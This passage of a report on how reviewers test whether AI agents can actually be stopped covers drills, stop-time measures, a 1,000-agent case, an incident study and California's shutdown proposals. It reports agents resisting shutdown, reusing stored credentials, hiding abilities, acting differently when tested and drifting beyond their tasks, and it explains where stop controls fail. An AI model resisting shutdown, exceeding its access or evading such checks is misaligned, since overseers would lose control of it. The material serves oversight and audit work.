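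An AI model is also harder to recertify than an aircraft. Engineers can test how flight software responds when a particular sensor fails, but retraining a model to remove one fault may change its other behaviour. Approvers should therefore check the repair and repeat the model's wider safety tests.

Some serious faults can be fixed without a full stop. In 2023, the American road safety regulator oversaw a recall of about two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature. The manufacturer sent a software update that added driver alerts and restrictions, and the cars stayed on the road. An AI developer can likewise repair a hosted model while it stays in service if the fault is well understood and the temporary risk is small. Otherwise, the developer should keep the model offline until the fix has passed its tests.

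## Testing the controls and judging whether they work

The insurer now has a list of stopping points, a set of triggers and a restart procedure, but most of the times in them are estimates. A reviewer, who may be an internal auditor, an outside evaluator or a government inspector, has to find out whether the controls would work in a real incident. The reviewer needs evidence that does not depend on the word of the people who run the system or on records that the agent can alter.

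### What to ask for and what counts as proof

For each stopping point, the reviewer should ask who can use it, how long it takes and what else stops working. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* gives companies similar advice and says they should keep the results of every test, including failures. According to Perez, Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard calls for developers to state how long a rollback or feature shutoff takes to reach every endpoint. This delay matters because a stop can look complete at the control panel well before it reaches the last machine.

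| Claim | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can stop every copy | The company's dashboard shows none running | The cloud company's own list of running programs shows none |
| Someone answers at any hour | A staff rota | Call records from an unannounced test at 3 a.m. |
| A stopped agent cannot act | The agent confirms that it has stopped | The bank's and database's logs show no later requests |
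| The agent cannot reach the controls | A prompt forbids it to try | A tester with the agent's credentials tries and fails |
| Staff can restart the service safely | A written procedure | Records of a full restart, with the names of the approvers |

The reviewer should also ask when each test took place and what has changed since. A company that reports ten drills and no failures may have run only easy drills or left out the bad results.

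Customers will rarely find this evidence in public. Perez cites a survey of 30 deployed AI agents in which 25 had no published results from internal safety tests. The insurer should therefore ask its suppliers for drill results before it signs a contract.

### Five measures

Companies can make a drill look better by choosing when to start and stop the clock, so the reviewer should fix the definitions beforehand:

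- Time from alert to decision runs from the first alert until an authorised person orders a measure or decides against one.
- Time from order to effect ends with the last action of the last copy, even if the control panel reported success earlier.
- The share of running copies halted is a percentage of all the copies running when the order went out, including any that the company did not know about.
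- The false-stop rate is the share of harmless test alarms for which staff stop the system.
- Time to restore runs from the stop until the service can again handle its normal load.

A test should include alarms for both real dangers and harmless events. Otherwise, a team could get a perfect score by stopping the system every time. A small test gives only a rough estimate of the false-stop rate. If staff wrongly stop the system for two of 20 harmless alarms, the measured rate is 10 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1 to 32 per cent.

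### Six drills, from a meeting room to a full restart

Each drill in this table is more realistic or more demanding than the one before. The pass marks are examples for the insurer's claims agent:

| Drill | What happens | What to measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Staff talk through invented alarms, and nothing stops | Alert to decision; false-stop rate | Decisions within 15 minutes; at most one false stop in 20 harmless alarms |
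| Stop of one agent | An engineer halts one copy in the middle of a payment | Order to effect | 30 seconds; no payment lost or sent twice |
| Unannounced stop of the live service | A staged alarm reaches the on-call engineer at night | Alert to decision; order to effect; share halted | Decision within 15 minutes; all 40 copies and the payments stopped within 5 more |
| Loss of the main channel | The reviewer blocks the usual stop service before the order | Order to effect by the backup route; share halted | All 40 copies within 15 minutes |
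| Refusal by an infrastructure owner | A cloud company, by arrangement, declines to help | Order to effect by another route; share halted | The insurer halts all 40 copies by itself |
| Full restart | Staff bring the service back after a complete stop | Time to restore | 8 hours, with people handling urgent claims meanwhile |

Tabletop exercises take so little effort that they can cover dozens of alarms, and they quickly expose problems such as two managers who each think the other has to decide. But they do not test the technical controls. Stopping one agent does, although it will not show whether the cloud platform restarts the agents when all 40 copies stop at once.

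An unannounced stop is the best test of the staff because they haven't prepared for it. One or two senior people should know about it so that they can end the drill if something goes wrong and keep staff from reporting it to the authorities as a real attack. The fallback should also be ready. Where a stop could injure someone, as in a hospital, the reviewer can instead test a full-size copy of the system on recorded cases. This gives weaker evidence, which the reviewer should note in the verdict.

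Blocking the main channel often reveals that the backup depends on it. For example, the emergency phone numbers may be in a document that staff can open only through the company network. In the refusal drill, the cloud company might refuse because it doubts that the order is genuine or worries about its other customers. The drill then measures how much the insurer can stop alone, and the reviewer should list whatever would still be running.

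To test the restart approval, the reviewer can leave a known fault in the version sent to the two approvers. If both approve it, the second approval adds little protection.

All six drills may miss how an agent might resist, so a tester should take the agent's place, with the same tools and credentials, and try to keep working after the stop order. The reviewer should also vary how the order reaches a real agent. Perez describes experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in their standing instructions than when it was in the user's message.

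### A drill with 1,000 agents

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and claims it can halt them all within five minutes. At 10:00 on a working day, the reviewer asks the duty engineer, without warning, to halt every agent. By 10:04, 970 have halted, and the company's dashboard shows none running even though 30 still are.

The reviewer then checks the cloud company's list of running programs and finds 30 more. A contractor launched them eight months ago for a trial, using a credential that nobody added to the inventory, so the stop service did not revoke it. The engineer takes until 10:50 to find and revoke it.

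The company halted 970 of its 1,000 agents in four minutes, but the other 30 ran for 50 minutes each and accounted for about 44 per cent of all running time after the order. This assumes that the 970 stopped at a steady rate, and so ran for two minutes each on average. On that assumption, they ran for 1,940 agent-minutes in total, compared with 1,500 for the other 30.

The reviewer should conclude that the company failed, because it claimed that it could stop every agent and it could not. The 30 agents that kept running share a cause, so a second order would leave all 30 running. Stopping 97 per cent would be reassuring if each agent had a separate 3 per cent chance of missing an order, because a second order would then leave only about one running. Any of the other 970 agents could also keep running after a stop order if it found the same credential, much as OpenAI's agents found stored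 credentials in July 2026.

A partial stop can still help. Halting 97 per cent of the agents would solve most of the problem if they were overloading a website with requests, but it would not help much if one remaining agent could delete a database or copy itself elsewhere.

The company then has to do five things:

1. Revoke the credential and find out what the 30 agents have done over the eight months.
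2. Search every connected service for other credentials that are missing from the inventory.
3. Issue new credentials only through a system that records them for the stop service and makes them expire.
4. Have the stop service compare its own count with the cloud company's list after every stop.
5. Repeat the drill without warning, after the reviewer has planted a harmless agent with an unlisted credential.

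Until the company passes the repeat test, it should withdraw any permission that could let an agent do irreparable harm within 50 minutes, because the full stop took that long.

Checking a sample would probably have missed the problem. If the reviewer had picked 20 of the 1,000 agents at random, the chance of picking none of the 30 would have been 54 per cent. A sample of about 95 would have had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. But a sample of any size drawn from the company's own list would have missed all 30, because they were not on the list.

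The drill also did not test how long the staff would take to decide on a stop, because the reviewer ordered this one.

### What happened in 1,213 real incidents

Perez's incident study, which found no stop in about 80 per cent of 1,213 cases, gives some idea of which failures a reviewer should look for first. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the records, which span 2003 to 2026. Perez left out 187 of the original 1,400 incidents because AI was only incidental to the harm.

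Perez counted a stop only if it interrupted the system's use or the harm. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but this does not count as a stop because the harm was already complete.

Perez did not classify a stop as impossible in principle in any of the 1,213 incidents. In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, somebody had a way to stop the system and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but somebody would first have had to create the technical means or the legal authority. Which of the two was missing depended on the harm and on the system's autonomy:

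| Incidents | Authority missing | Technical means missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| | | | |
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assisting a person's decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The first four rows and the last three each divide up the same 632 incidents. Reviewers should first ask who has the authority to halt a service if it spreads deepfakes or scores people for risk, but for an agent or robot they should first test whether the stop works. However, 18 of the 51 technical gaps in the physical harm row involved chatbots and other conversational systems rather than physical machines, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice.

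People stopped 32 per cent of the agentic systems in the study, compared with 18 per cent of the non-agentic ones. Perez could not tell whether this was because institutions are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous. Only two incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped or corrected. A Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the chatbot Grok kept returning to a political topic in 2025 despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

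These results have several weaknesses:

- Besides missing many successful stops, the database favours visible harms such as deepfakes over quieter failures. The median incident dates from 2024, before most of today's agents.
- The two language models agreed on what stopped the system in 80 per cent of cases, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 per cent. Perez also re-examined 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed and changed five.
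- The coding rules treated harm from AI-generated content on platforms as a legal gap, even though no one can reliably screen such content in advance. Someone who gave more weight to this technical limit would count many fewer legal gaps.
- The table's breakdown was not among the hypotheses that Perez registered in advance, and the agentic row rests on only 35 incidents. His labels for autonomy were among the least reliable.

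The contrast between physical and other harms is large enough that moderate coding errors would probably not remove it. The 14 per cent figure for agentic systems is much less certain. The 340 unused stops may matter most to a reviewer, because a test that begins with an order to stop cannot detect a failure to use the stop.

### Six scenarios and their warning signs

Perez also describes six scenarios in which a stop fails, drawn from the literature and from documented incidents. Each would leave a different sign in a drill or in the records:

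| Scenario | Why the stop fails | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| An agent sells a customer's investments faster than the customer can read the confirmations | The harm is complete before anyone reacts | The time from alert to effect is longer than the agent needs for an irreversible action |
| An agent lets an oven overheat while only a child is at home | The person present has no account | A tester without a password cannot turn the device off |
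| An agent diverts electricity from desalination plants to its own computing | The plants stay down after the agent stops | Restoring the service takes longer than the reserves last |
| A system gets round a frontier model's safeguard and uses the model to cause a catastrophe | The system hides the evidence and resists | Its logs have gaps or disagree with outside records |
| An assistant drifts beyond its task in small, reasonable steps | No single step justifies a stop | Every action passes review, but the agent's access or spending keeps growing |
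| A pilot continues an unstable approach to a runway | The pilot does not use the available stop | The records show that a trigger was met and nobody gave an order |

In the last scenario, the pilot should break off the landing and try again, which is called a go-around. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation study in which pilots did this in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches. Aviation has responded with automated warnings that are hard to ignore. A company whose staff do not respond to triggers has a similar problem, which a faster stop button will not fix.

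Drift is easier to detect in a sequence of actions than in any single action. In one experiment that Perez describes, a monitor caught about 95 per cent of violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened. A reviewer can replay such a sequence to check whether the company's monitoring raises an alert before the end.

The desalination scenario has a partial precedent. In early September 2026, a bacterial bloom at sea shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity. No AI was involved, but the event showed that a country can suddenly lose much of its water supply. In such a scenario, the reviewer should test the reserves and manual procedures as well as the stop.

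The catastrophe scenario is the hardest to test, because a capable system may avoid any behaviour that would give it away. A year without incidents is therefore weak evidence that the controls work.

### Who should do the checking

American law requires process plants to maintain their emergency shutdown systems. Perez proposes a similar duty for every site where someone can halt an AI agent, and California is considering requiring proof that the duty has been met.

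In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). He then asked a group of experts for further proposals, which he presented in Washington on 18 November. The proposals include an emergency power for the state to order shutdowns and a requirement that developers of large AI systems demonstrate that they can shut their models down, CalMatters reported.

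Under the proposals, companies would prepare what *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) calls "verified risk-containment protocols". *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* (Al Bayan) reports that these would cover stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access, in coordination with cloud companies. Independent technical bodies would test the procedures periodically and check that models cannot resist shutdown or copy parts of themselves to other servers.

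Licensed verification organisations would turn California's standards into tests and send their unredacted findings to regulators, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The proposal is not binding unless the legislature passes it, and lawmakers can introduce bills from 7 December.

An auditor whose income depends on the company has a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The experts would let the state revoke an auditor's licence for a lack of independence or expertise. They also suggest that state officials could assign auditors instead of letting companies choose their own. Assigning auditors addresses the pressure Saurous described more directly, but the state would need enough qualified auditors.

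A reviewer's independence depends on access as much as on payment. Bureau of AI argues that a reviewer who sees only what the company selects is external but not independent. OpenAI's one-week limit on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much such a selection can leave out. For a shutdown demonstration, the reviewer should choose the time and the systems and get the count of running copies directly from the cloud company.

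The company's own staff can carry out the order to stop the system while the reviewer watches. The reviewer then does not need an account with the power to stop it, which an attacker could steal. The full results should go to the regulator and the company, but the agent should not have access to them, because a list of failed controls would also help someone trying to get around them. The public can still learn whether the company passed.

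### How a passed test can mislead

California's experts also want audits that assess risk accurately and are more than "regulatory theater", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). Even a test run honestly and independently can create too much confidence, partly because companies can run only a few realistic drills. A control that fails one time in ten will pass ten drills in a row about 35 per cent of the time.

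Systems also change after a test; somebody may create an unlisted credential the next morning. If such mistakes happen at random times and every drill catches them, a yearly drill leaves each one undiscovered for six months on average, and a monthly drill for about two weeks. Automatically comparing the inventory with the cloud company's records every day would find most of them sooner, at little cost.

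An agent may behave differently in a test than in real use. Perez notes that models often suspect when they are being tested, and that researchers have trained one to hide an ability unless it received a password. Halting in every announced drill is therefore weak evidence that an agent will halt in a real emergency. Unannounced stops during ordinary work reduce this problem, as does having a tester try to defeat the controls.

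A demonstration also covers only the copies that the company can reach. Al Bayan reports that California's experts acknowledged how hard it is to disable models already running on outside servers. A developer could pass every drill on its own machines while a stolen copy of the model runs elsewhere.

A pass may do the most harm if managers treat it as permission to give agents more access, because the system they run will then no longer be the one the reviewer tested. The reviewer can make this less likely by writing a narrow verdict. For an insurer, the reviewer could write that on a given night, staff halted all 40 copies of the agent in 50 seconds and suspended payments in four minutes, while the main network was working and the agent did not resist. "The insurer can stop its agent" would be broader than the test supports. The verdict should expire after a fixed period, or earlier if the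 insurer changes the model, adds a tool or widens the agent's permissions.
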